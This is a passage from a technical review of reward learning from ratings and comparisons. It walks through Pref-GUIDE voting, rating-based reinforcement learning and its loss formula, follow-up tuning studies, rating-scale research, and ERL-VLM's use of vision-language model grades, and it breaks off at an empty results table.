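Some evaluators were attentive and others were not, so Ji and Chen added a step called voting. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. Each model compared pairs of clips from everybody's sessions, and the votes were averaged to give each pair a new label between 0 and 1. If 40 of the 50 models rated clip A higher, the label was 0.8. A final reward model was trained on these labels. Because each model voted only on which clip was better, an evaluator who used only the top of the scale counted as much as one who used all of it.

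Ji and Chen resumed training each agent from the state saved when its evaluator left, for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. They report results for all 50 evaluators and for the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, whose guidance had produced better agents in the earlier work on GUIDE. With the top 15, models trained on one person's comparisons beat GUIDE's regression in all three games. With all 50, they fell slightly behind it in Find Treasure. Converting scores into comparisons therefore helps when the scores are good but doesn't make up for poor ones. Voting gave the best results in every game for both groups. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it also beat a reward that experts wrote by hand, based on distances and the area explored.

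Ji and Chen also removed parts of the method, using the top 15. Performance dropped noticeably without the window, when the method compared scores from any two moments in a session. This is better evidence of drift than the maps of similar clips, because it shows that comparisons between distant moments make the agent worse. Performance also fell without the margin, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that small differences between scores are mostly noise. A simple majority label did worse than the averaged votes, which keep the degree of agreement. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons worked well in Bowling but did worse than voting in the two harder games, where different people's labels for similar clips conflicted.

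Voting worked about as well with all 50 evaluators as with the best 15. The 15 people with the lowest test scores, 30% of the group, supplied between 29% and 30% of the winning votes, so their models agreed with the consensus almost as often as the other evaluators' models did. Ji and Chen take this to mean that averaging dilutes the noise in weaker evaluators' scores and keeps the useful part. They used the same five-second window and 5% margin for everyone, and suggest that a short warm-up session could set both for each person.

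## Grades as classes of return: rating-based reinforcement learning

Unlike Pref-GUIDE, White and colleagues' method keeps the level of a person's scores. The person watches short clips one at a time and grades each one, and the reward model learns to predict the grades.

The method treats each grade as a range of returns. For the hospital robot, bad rides have returns below some value, good rides have returns above a higher value, and acceptable rides lie in between. The algorithm works out the boundaries from how often the nurse presses each button, without her specifying them. This is how it gets distances from grades that only give an order.

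### From a predicted return to a predicted grade

The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a segment $\sigma$, and their discounted sum is the predicted return $\hat R$. A network's outputs can be of any size, so White and colleagues rescale the returns. If $\hat R_{\text{low}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest predicted returns among the rated segments, the scaled return is

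$$R=\frac{\hat R-\hat R_{\text{low}}}{\hat R_{\text{high}}-\hat R_{\text{low}}}$$

which runs from 0 to 1.

If the predicted returns run from −4 to 16, a ride with a return of 6 gets a scaled return of 0.5. The scaled return depends on the other rides in the set, so adding a ride with a return of 36 lowers the first ride's scaled return to 0.25.

The boundaries $0=B_0\le B_1\le\dots\le B_n=1$ divide this scale into $n$ classes, one for each grade. The algorithm sorts the scaled returns and places the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the person gave that grade. Suppose the nurse has graded ten rides, two as bad, five as acceptable and three as good, and the model's scaled returns for them are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The first boundary goes halfway between the second and third values, at 0.2, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth,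 at 0.7.

Only the counts have to match. The two rides below 0.2 may not be the two the nurse called bad, and early in training they often aren't. White and colleagues chose this rule because people use the grades in different proportions. A strict nurse's own habits determine how wide her "good" class is, so no one has to set a threshold for her.

The model then turns a scaled return into a probability for each grade $i$:

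$$Q_\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product $(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})$ is negative only when $R$ lies between the two boundaries. The minus sign in front of it then makes the exponent positive, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ controls how sharply the probabilities change, and a large $k$ suits a rater who seldom makes mistakes. The loss is the cross-entropy, the sum of $-\log Q_\sigma(c)$ over all rated segments, where $c$ is the grade the person gave.

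With five equally wide classes, $k=30$ and a scaled return of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Grade | Range of returns | Exponent | Probability | Loss if the person gives this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.2 | −4.5 | 0.005 | 5.28 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.19 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.19 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | −4.5 | 0.005 | 5.28 |

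A prediction two steps from the person's grade therefore incurs about three times the penalty of a prediction one step away. An ordinary classifier has no built-in ordering of the grades.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, uses the same loss but prints the exponent without the minus sign or $k$. In that form, the class that contains the return would get the lowest probability, so implementations need the minus sign.

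### What the formula assumes about distance

Multiplying out the exponent gives a term $-kR^2$, which is the same for every grade and therefore cancels. What remains is simple. The logarithm of the odds between two neighbouring grades is a straight line in $R$:

$$\log\frac{Q(i+1)}{Q(i)}=k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)\,(R-B_{i+1})$$

Two neighbouring grades are equally likely exactly at the boundary between them, as White and colleagues intended. As the return rises above the boundary, the odds increasingly favour the higher grade. With two grades and a boundary at $b$, the right-hand side is $k(R-b)$, so the formula becomes ordinary logistic regression on good and bad labels.

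The equation also shows that White and colleagues are wrong to say that the probability of a grade peaks when the return is at the centre of its class. This is exactly true only for the middle grade, and very nearly true for the two grades beside it. The bottom grade has no grade below it, so its probability keeps rising as the return falls to $R=0$. In the example with five classes, it is 0.76 at the centre of the bottom class and 0.92 at $R=0$. The top grade behaves in the same way at the other end of the scale. These peaks at the ends do no harm in themselves, since the worst ride should be the most likely to earn the worst grade, but they change where training puts the returns.

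Let $m_i$ be the midpoint of class $i$, and let $\bar m$ be the average of all the midpoints, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to the grades. For a segment that the person graded $c$, the slope of the log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log Q(c)}{\partial R}=2k\,(m_c-\bar m)$$

Training raises a segment's return when the midpoint of its grade is higher than the model predicted, and lowers it when the midpoint is lower. The midpoints act as numerical values for the grades. In the ten-ride example, they are 0.1 for bad, 0.45 for acceptable and 0.85 for good. These values come from the nurse's counts and the model's current ordering of the rides, not from anyone's choice, and they change as the model learns.

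With three grades and $k=30$, the grades tend towards equal spacing. If a network could place each ride wherever the loss is lowest, with the boundaries updated after every step, all the bad rides would move to 0 and all the good ones to 1. If the acceptable rides sat at 0.3, the model would give them a higher probability of being "bad" than "good", and the loss would push them up. At 0.7 it would push them down, so they would settle at 0.5. A real network can't place rides one by one, so this is a tendency rather than a guaranteed result. Still, the method is biased towards the same even steps that a designer would get by writing 0, 1 and 2, even though it seems to take its distances from the data.

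The same pull draws all rides with the same grade towards a single return, even if the nurse would rank some above others if asked. White and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't try to separate segments within a grade, and they suggest using ratings for fast early learning and comparisons for later refinement. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) proved in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the loss can rule out the reward the person has in mind.

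The model also behaves oddly when a grade is never used. If the nurse never presses "acceptable", White and colleagues give that class zero width, so both its boundaries might lie at 0.5. A ride with a return of exactly 0.5 then has an exponent of 0 for all three grades, so the model gives "acceptable" a probability of one third.

### Simulated raters: two tasks and a disagreement

White and colleagues first tested the method with simulated raters on two tasks from the benchmark of Lee and colleagues. In Walker, a two-legged figure has to walk, and Quadruped uses a four-legged figure. The competing method learned from simulated comparisons in which the segment with the higher true reward always won. Each method received 1,000 answers in Walker and 2,000 in Quadruped. To choose a segment for grading, the rating-based method trained several reward models and picked the segment on which they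 disagreed most.

Over ten runs for each setting, more grades helped in Walker, where the method beat learning from comparisons when it used five or six grades. In Quadruped, it beat comparisons when it used two or three, and performance fell as the number of grades rose. White and colleagues suspected that the simulated rater's equally spaced thresholds caused the decline.

Testing ratings and comparisons with equal numbers of answers favours comparisons in one respect. Kharyal and colleagues note that each comparison involves two segments, so a person would have to assess twice as many segments to give the same number of answers.

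In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) returned to these tasks to find out which settings matter, and added a third task, a running robot called Cheetah. They explained the decline differently. Raters grade segments early in training, when the policy is nearly random and most of its behaviour is poor, so the higher grades have few examples. Unbalanced grades are a weakness of the method, and White and colleagues also list them among its limits. But the new results cast doubt on the decline itself, because on Quadruped six grades did better than two at every value of $k$ that Rose and colleagues tried.

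| $k$ | Quadruped, two grades | Quadruped, six grades | Six grades, alternative formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 133 | 228 | 615 |
| 0.5 | 178 | 370 | 406 |
| 1 | 149 | 478 | 560 |
| 5 | 248 | 474 | 446 |
| 10 | 197 | 381 | 196 |

The last column uses a formula that Rose and colleagues propose as a replacement, which measures the distance from the return to the centre of the class:

$$Q_\sigma(i)\propto e^{-k(R-m_i)^2}$$

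If class $i$ has midpoint $m_i$ and width $w_i$, then $(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})=(R-m_i)^2-w_i^2/4$, so the original formula is the new one with each grade's weight multiplied by $e^{k w_i^2/4}$. When all classes have the same width, this factor cancels and the two formulas are identical. When the widths differ, the most likely grade under the new formula no longer changes at the class boundaries. In the example with ten rides, it would change from bad to acceptable at 0.275 instead of 0.2, and from acceptable to good at 0.65 instead of 0.7.

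With $k=0.1$, the factor is at most 1.025, so the two formulas make almost the same predictions for any widths. Yet in the first row of the table, one produced an average of 228 and the other 615. The choice of formula is very unlikely to have caused that difference. Chance variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and it makes the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret.

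Rose and colleagues recommend a $k$ near 1, which did best with the original formula in four of the six combinations of task and number of grades. This is surprising because the predicted grade then depends only weakly on the return. With five equal classes, $k=1$ and a return of 0.5, the formula gives the middle grade a probability of 0.22, each neighbour 0.21 and each end 0.18. A segment at the bottom of the scale has only a 0.26 probability of getting the bottom grade. The average midpoint $\bar m$ also stays between 0.43 and 0.57 whatever the return. Training therefore pushes segments with grades 0 and 1 towards the bottom of the scale and those with grades 3 and 4 towards the top, and it matters little whether the person chose 0 or 1, or 3 or 4. If that works about as well as sharper settings, these tasks may need only a rough separation of poor behaviour from good.

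The simulated rater's standards mattered too. In Cheetah, Rose and colleagues divided an assumed maximum reward of 15, 20, 25 or 30 into equal classes. A lower maximum makes high grades easier to get. With the original formula, the best maximum was 25 for two grades and 20 for six. A person's strictness can therefore affect the result even though the algorithm fits its boundaries to the number of segments that person puts in each grade, because strictness also determines which segments share a grade.

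The rest of the study tests common choices in training a neural network. Changing the function that each unit applies to its input raised the result for two grades in Cheetah from 130 to almost 300. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, helped in most settings but in no regular pattern. For Walker with two grades and the original formula, the average return was 564 without dropout, 614 with 5% of units off, 407 with 20% and 599 with 25%, each over three runs. With all the preferred settings combined, Rose and colleagues report better results with two grades in all three tasks, and steadier results across different numbers of grades in Walker. They call the study a work in progress, and it involved no human raters. Its results show that the choice of network can change the outcome as much as the number of grades does, so a comparison of two feedback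 methods means little unless both have been tuned similarly.

### Twenty people and two grades

White and colleagues also tested the method on 20 people who had never seen the tasks before. Seven taught a simulated robot called Cheetah to run, seven taught the snake-like Swimmer to move forward, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. After watching sample videos of good and bad behaviour, each participant spent 30 minutes grading single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The agent learned during the session and then continued alone until it had taken four million steps.

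The study used only two grades, good and bad, so it tests whether people should judge clips one at a time or in pairs, but not whether a third or fourth grade helps.

In Cheetah, agents trained on grades did about as well as those trained on comparisons, and White and colleagues describe the overall result for grades as similar or better. Giving both methods the same amount of time is fair, because feedback takes up people's time. Using the same participants for both also removes some of the effect of differences between people. But with only seven people per task, one participant can change the average. In Cheetah, the agent trained on one participant's grades had a final reward below −10, while the other runs with either method ended above zero and usually above 20.

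White and colleagues responded by plotting the top three participants for each task, and grades came out consistently ahead in these plots. This is weak evidence because they chose the subset after seeing the results, and dropping four of the seven people removes far more than one misunderstanding of the task. Picking the best three also favours the method with more variable results. If two methods have the same average but one has more failures and more successes, its top three will look better.

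They also report trials by an expert, who did better with grades than with comparisons in both Cheetah and Swimmer. The expert was one of the paper's authors and completed a single run per method and task, so these trials show what the method can do when an expert uses it but can't settle which method is better. The backflip has no reward to measure, so White and colleagues watched videos of the best agents. They found that the agents had learned the movement under both methods, and judged the version learned from grades closer to what they had in mind. They don't report asking anyone else to judge the videos without knowing which method had produced them.

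### Speed and effort

Participants gave an average of 14.03 grades or 8.7 comparisons a minute. The difference in speed was largest in Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a grade, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. White and colleagues conclude that grading is easier and more efficient than comparing.

Participants gave 14 grades a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, partly because each comparison meant watching two clips instead of one. They got through more clips by comparing, at 17.4 a minute. Which method is better depends on how much the reward model learns from each answer. A grade can be compared with every other grade in the data, which favours grading, but it can't separate two clips that were both graded "good".

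An older study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Each of its seven tasks had 100 online workers. Half gave each item a number, and the other half judged which of two items had the larger number. Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task.

| Task | Time to compare | Time to score | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
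|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality, clarity and relevance of advertising taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 29% | 31% |
| Areas of circles | 98 s | 181 s | 6% | 18% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 144 s | 525 s | 40% | 46% |
| Ages from photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 84 s | 305 s | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of image search results | 105 s | 185 s | 22% | 27% |

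To make the errors comparable, Shah, Parekh and colleagues turned the scores into an order and counted how often two consecutive items were in the wrong order. The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those they counted how often people disagreed. Both groups worked on the same questions, but one saw them in pairs. If each question appeared in one pair, that group gave half as many answers, which is enough to explain most of the time saved on circles, ages, notes and search results. Comparing spelling mistakes and distances took less than a third of the time needed to score them, because deciding which number is larger is much less work than finding the number.

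These workers gave exact numbers, such as a distance or a relevance score from 0 to 100, whereas a person with two or three buttons has much less to decide. The study is therefore good evidence against asking for fine scores, but little evidence about coarse grades. Its times don't conflict with those of White and colleagues, since people in both studies got through items faster in pairs. The accuracy results are harder to dismiss, because people made fewer mistakes in direct comparisons than in the orderings inferred from their separate scores, and White and colleagues did not measure how accurate their participants' grades were.

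Participants in the user study also said they found comparisons more demanding and difficult than grades, felt more insecure and discouraged when comparing, and believed they had done better when grading. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge. Metz and colleagues note that researchers use comparisons widely because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. These answers contradict that assumption for short clips of robots and two grades, but they come from only 20 people, and White and colleagues report no statistical test.

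Kharyal and colleagues later measured the effort of grading with a standard workload questionnaire. The average was 2.05 on a scale from 1 (lowest workload) to 7, which shows that grading is light work. Their participants didn't give comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether grading is lighter work than comparing. The survey began after the first three of the eight participants had finished.

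### How many grades a person should have

The same expert who tested both methods also graded clips of Cheetah using each number of grades from two to eight. Agents did better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that raters become less consistent when there are so many grades that it is hard to give each a clear meaning. With one rater and three runs per setting, the results for two and eight grades could easily have been different.

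Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many grades to use when rating clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, of Hopper moving forward, or of both. Participants could use any number from two upwards and add a lower grade if they later saw something worse than before. They used between 4 and 12 grades, with an average of 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for Hopper. The instructions may have influenced these choices, because they described four levels of behaviour for each robot. For Hopper, the levels were falling over at once, briefly trying to stand, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row.

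Questionnaire researchers have spent a century studying how many grades a rating scale should have, with larger samples. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited on scales with 2 to 11 grades and on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later. The table gives the correlation between the ratings on the two occasions, and two of the opinions respondents gave of each scale, scored out of 100.

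| Number of grades | Correlation between the two occasions | "Quick to use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman generally recommend seven, nine or ten grades, but five or even three when people are under time pressure. The nurse's three buttons score poorly on expression and consistency, though consistency drops only modestly. People perceive seven grades as hardly slower to use than three.

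*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) reports a similar turning point among 3,434 school students in Taiwan who rated their interest in different kinds of work. Reliability, here meaning how well the ratings distinguish between people despite random error, rose quickly up to seven or eight options and slowly after that. It was highest for a 101-point scale and a continuous slider, so the study found no sign that fine scales do harm.

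In their simulations with 11 questions and 200 people, going from three answer options to seven raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.848. With 61 questions, it rose only from 0.967 to 0.975. Asking many questions can therefore make up for having few options on each. A reward model that learns from a thousand graded clips is closer to the long questionnaire, if many of the clips resemble each other.

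None of the questionnaire studies involved judging a moving robot for two seconds, and a rater who sees hundreds of clips may tire in ways that a shopper filling in a five-item form does not. When Yu and colleagues repeated clips, people gave the same score from 0 to 10 only a quarter of the time. The evidence favours about five to seven grades when raters have time to think and three when they must be quick, but it doesn't support a more exact figure. The choice also depends on the algorithm. The results of White and colleagues' method changed considerably when Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of grades for the robot arm, so the best scale for the rater may not be the best for that method's loss.

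### Learning a class and a number together

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that a person who grades a clip does two things at once, choosing a category and estimating how far the clip is from some standard. They keep the class formula and add a regression, which trains the predicted return to match a number computed from the grade. For a segment of $T$ steps with grade $c$, the target is in effect

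$$y=\log(1+\alpha\,T\,c)$$

with $\alpha=0.5$. The logarithm keeps high grades from producing very large targets, which Wu and colleagues say makes training more stable.

It is also a strong assumption about the distances between ratings. For the 50-step segments that White and colleagues used, a bad clip has a target of 0, an acceptable one about 3.3 and a good one about 3.9, so the gap between bad and acceptable is almost five times the gap between acceptable and good. Under these values, a policy that produces only acceptable rides averages 3.3, while one that produces good and bad rides equally often averages about 2, so the hospital should prefer the first. That may well be the right choice for a machine that moves among patients, but the preference comes from the logarithm, not from anything the nurse said. Longer segments widen the gap between bad and acceptable, while the gap between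 acceptable and good stays at about 0.7.

The two parts of the method also disagree. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the regression puts acceptable clips at about 0.83, whereas the class formula with three grades and $k=30$ tends to pull them towards 0.5. A weighted sum of the two losses has to settle the conflict:

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2u_c^2}+\log u_c+\frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2u_r^2}+\log u_r$$

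The model learns the two values $u_c$ and $u_r$ along with the reward. Each stands for the uncertainty of one part, and a larger value gives that part less weight. The logarithms keep training from making both values so large that the grades have almost no effect. Setting the derivative with respect to $u_c$ to zero gives $u_c^2=L_{\text{class}}$, and the same holds for the regression. A part with a loss of 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and a part with a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 2. The part that the network currently fits better gets more weight, even if the other part better represents what the person meant.

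Wu and colleagues justify the regression partly by saying that the original loss ignores the order of the grades and so treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. An ordinary classifier does ignore the order, but the original loss does not, as the rising losses in the five-class example show. A better argument for the regression is that it gives the returns a fixed level, which is lost when they are rescaled to between 0 and 1. With regression, a clip with a target of 0 keeps that target whatever other clips are added to the data.

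They tested the method on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to Quadruped, using scales of two to six grades, 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting. It consistently beat the original method. With a suitable number of grades, it also beat an agent trained on the true reward in every task. The second result is less surprising because a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, and because choosing the best of five scales after the runs gave the method five chances to the other agent's one. Someone with a real task and no true reward could not choose the scale this way.

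Wu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. Learned weights generally did better than equal ones, and both losses together generally did better than either alone. In the pole-balancing task and Walker, equal weights or the regression alone were slightly ahead at some numbers of grades. The original method ran with $k=30$ in these tests, although Rose and colleagues had recommended a value near 1 a few months earlier, so part of its deficit may come from tuning. As in the tuning study, programs supplied all the grades, using thresholds the researchers set by hand for each task. The experiments therefore show that adding a number to the class can help an agent learn, but not whether the logarithm's distances match those a person has in mind.

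## Unbalanced and mistaken grades: ERL-VLM

Simulated raters can't grade a task that has no built-in reward, and human raters have limited time. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore used a vision-language model as the rater. Such a model takes images and text as input and answers in text. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that Google has since replaced several times.

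Luu and colleagues sent Gemini two requests for each grade. In the first, they gave it an image of the scene and a task, such as "open the drawer", and asked it to analyse the image in terms of that task. In the second, they returned the analysis and asked for a grade from a list such as bad, average and good. Training White and colleagues' reward model on these grades was often unstable, even when the grades were reasonable. Luu and colleagues attributed the instability to some grades being more common than others and to mistakes in individual grades. They called the corrected method ERL-VLM.

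### A batch with only one grade

A neural network learns from one small sample of its data at a time, called a batch. Luu and colleagues rescale the predicted returns and set the class boundaries separately in each batch. An untrained agent does almost everything badly, so a batch may contain only bad clips.

Suppose a batch contains four rides by the hospital robot, all graded bad, with predicted returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Rescaling turns these into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The "bad" class has to contain all four rides, so both inner boundaries move to 1 and the other two classes have no width. The ride with a predicted return of 3 is now at the top of the scale, where the formula gives each of the three grades a probability of one third.

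If the same ride is instead in a batch with another bad ride at 0, an acceptable one at 6 and a good one at 10, its scaled return is 0.3 and the boundaries are 0.45 and 0.8. With $k=30$, the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.97, even though the ride and its predicted return haven't changed.

Luu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on such batches tends to predict the most common grade for every clip. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because every clear answer identifies a better clip and a worse one.

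### Sampling and weighting the grades

The first fix is stratified sampling, which draws some clips from every grade for each batch, so the reward model always scores good and bad clips on the same scale. The second is to weight the loss more heavily for clips with rarer grades. Usually, a grade that appears $N_i$ times among $N$ clips gets the weight $N/(nN_i)$, where $n$ is the number of grades. In a batch with eight bad rides, three acceptable ones and one good one, the weights are 0.5, 1.33 and 4, so each grade has the same total weight.

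Stratified sampling can only draw on grades the rater has already given, so it can't help before the first good grade arrives. In the robot-arm tests, a batch held 512 clips. A random batch of that size would contain no good grades only 0.6% of the time if 1% of all grades were good, but 60% of the time if 0.1% were good.

Both repairs also give mistakes in the rare grades more influence. Suppose 980 of 1,000 rides are bad and 20 are good, and a rater using two grades gets 5% of each kind wrong. The rater then grades 68 rides as good, of which 49 are bad. If half of every batch comes from the rides graded good, 42% of the bad rides sampled have the wrong grade, instead of 5%. Balancing the grades therefore makes a loss that tolerates errors more important.

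### Why a wrong grade costs less under absolute error

Luu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the grade given. Let $p$ be the probability the model assigned to that grade. The error on the given grade is $1-p$, and the errors on the other grades also add up to $1-p$, so the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big|\mu(i)-Q(i)\big| = 2-2p$$

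where $\mu(i)$ is 1 for the given grade and 0 for the rest. Cross-entropy, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$ falls, whereas the absolute error never exceeds 2. The slope of the absolute error with respect to the return is $2p$ times the slope of the cross-entropy. This factor determines how strongly a grade pulls on the reward model.

| Probability of the given grade | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Pull, as a multiple of the pull under cross-entropy |
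|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of nine correct grades in a batch and 0.01 to one wrong grade. The wrong grade accounts for 83% of the total cross-entropy but 52% of the total absolute error. Its gradient, relative to that of a correct grade, is 90 times smaller under absolute error than under cross-entropy.

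Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a general result about this loss. If a share $\eta$ of the grades is wrong, and each wrong grade is equally likely, then

$$L_{\text{noisy}} = 2\eta+\Big(1-\frac{n\,\eta}{n-1}\Big)L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on correct grades. With three grades and 30% errors, the noisy loss is $0.6+0.55\,L_{\text{clean}}$. The model with the lowest loss on the noisy grades therefore also has the lowest loss on the correct ones, as long as fewer than two thirds of the grades are wrong. In one of their tests, 60% of the labels on images of handwritten digits were wrong. A network trained with absolute error still classified 98% of new images correctly, against 59% with cross-entropy.

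The proof applies only loosely to rating-based learning because raters' errors aren't evenly spread. A rater confuses "acceptable" with "good" more often than "bad" with "good". Ghosh and colleagues also prove a result for uneven errors, but it requires a model that could reach zero loss on correct grades, and the rating formula never gives any grade a probability of 1. Wrong grades also change the counts that set the class boundaries, regardless of which loss is used.

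Absolute error also reduces the influence of correct grades that the model has not yet learned to predict. It may therefore treat a network's first good clips just like wrongly graded ones. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this can slow training. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) found that absolute error can perform poorly on difficult data, and proposed losses between absolute error and cross-entropy. According to *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019), absolute error tolerates wrong labels because it puts the most weight on examples with probabilities near 0.5.

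The size of the benefit also depends on $k$. Luu and colleagues print the rating formula without $k$, which is equivalent to setting $k=1$. With three grades, every probability is then at least 0.125, so the cross-entropy is at most 2.08. If the classes are equally wide, a ride at the bottom of the scale has a probability of 0.43 of being graded bad and 0.22 of being graded good. Absolute error then halves the relative pull of a wrong "good" instead of dividing it by 90. If the experiments used this version of the formula, tolerance of wrong grades may explain only part of the reported improvement.

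### Why label smoothing did not help

Label smoothing, a common alternative, trains the model to be a little less certain of every label. Luu and colleagues tried it with cross-entropy on a drawer-opening task with three grades, replacing the target of 1 for the given grade with 0.933 and giving the other two grades 0.033 each. It was ineffective, and they say this is probably because the share of wrong grades is hard to estimate.

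The smoothing setting implies that 6.7% of grades are wrong. In a separate check on the same task, about 35% of Gemini's good and bad grades were wrong. Smoothing also treats every clip alike. With three equally wide classes, it moves the value the loss assigns to "good" from 0.83 to 0.80, and the value for "bad" from 0.17 to 0.20. If the model already assigns a probability near 1 to a ride being bad, smoothing reduces the effect of a mistaken "good" grade by only about 5%. The test covered one task and one setting, so a higher setting might have done better.

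### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM mainly with RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that uses a vision-language model to choose which of two images is closer to the goal. Both methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same number of queries, with three runs per task. Three tasks came from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. They were sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal, and each method had 10,000 queries per task. The other tasks came from ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent follows written instructions such as "Pick up the tomato from the sink". There, 1,500 queries covered 20 instructions, or 75 each.

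ERL-VLM beat every competing method on six of seven tasks, counting each of the four types of ALFRED instruction as a task. RL-VLM-F matched it on the seventh, the drawer task. In ALFRED, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing, which Luu and colleagues attribute to the small number of queries and the little information in each comparison. ERL-VLM also beat training on the simulator's reward at picking up and putting down objects, where that reward came only on success.

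The ALFRED results favour grades less clearly than they seem to. Each query for grades returned one per action, so a 12-action sequence produced 12 grades, whereas a comparison of two sequences produced one answer. The four types of instruction also aren't independent. Luu and colleagues explain on their project page that an agent had to pick up an object before it could go on to the next instruction, and that RL-VLM-F failed at that first step.

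Later work also narrows the gap in MetaWorld. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), RL-VLM-F used the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and succeeded every time on the same three tasks. Using the best checkpoint of each run inflates any method's score, but the result shows that learning from comparisons can solve these tasks. Rater mistakes also harm learning from comparisons. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that labelling errors can make RL-VLM-F settle on poor policies, and that adding its reward interfered with learning in three of five tasks.

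Luu and colleagues removed their fixes one at a time in MetaWorld. The absolute-error loss made the largest difference, and balancing the grades helped most on the puck and drawer tasks. RL-VLM-F improved only slightly when they trained it with the absolute-error loss too. They take this as a sign that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem for RL-VLM-F than wrong answers.

Two grades worked best for the puck task, where the puck is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer task, where the drawer can be partly open. With two or four grades, Gemini sometimes graded an open drawer as bad, which Luu and colleagues suspect reflects a bias in the model.

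They also asked Gemini ten times to grade images from an expert's run of each task. Its good and bad grades matched actual success or failure 90% of the time for the puck, 65% for the drawer and 67% for the ball. Accuracy varied little between the ten attempts, so they consider the inconsistencies minor. But about a third of the drawer and ball grades were still wrong. If Gemini makes the same mistake about the same kind of image each time, the reward model will learn that mistake under either loss.

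Finally, they trained a real Sawyer robot arm from 50 human demonstrations per task, which Gemini graded afterwards. ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for training with a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for copying the demonstrations. All three methods did well at sweeping a bowl across a line. In the banana task, the other two methods moved the gripper close to the banana but closed it in the wrong place. This experiment shows that the grades were useful, but it didn't test the repairs separately.

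### The same repairs with human raters

Luu and colleagues didn't test human raters, but the imbalance doesn't depend on who gives the grades. A nurse watching an untrained robot will also press "bad" nearly every time, so stratified sampling and weighting should help with her grades too.

The case for absolute error is weaker. Some human mistakes are random, but the drift that Yu and colleagues found affects most of the later grades in the same direction, so a reward model can't average it out.

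The results for two, three and four grades apply to Gemini 1.5 Pro and the wording of the requests, not to human raters. White and colleagues' expert did well with as many as seven grades. The number of queries doesn't apply to human raters either, because 10,000 grades would take a person 12 hours per task at the 14 grades a minute that White and colleagues measured.

### How well newer models grade robots

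Newer models still make large mistakes when they grade robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model graded the robot's progress on its task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A person had checked every reference grade.

| Model | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|
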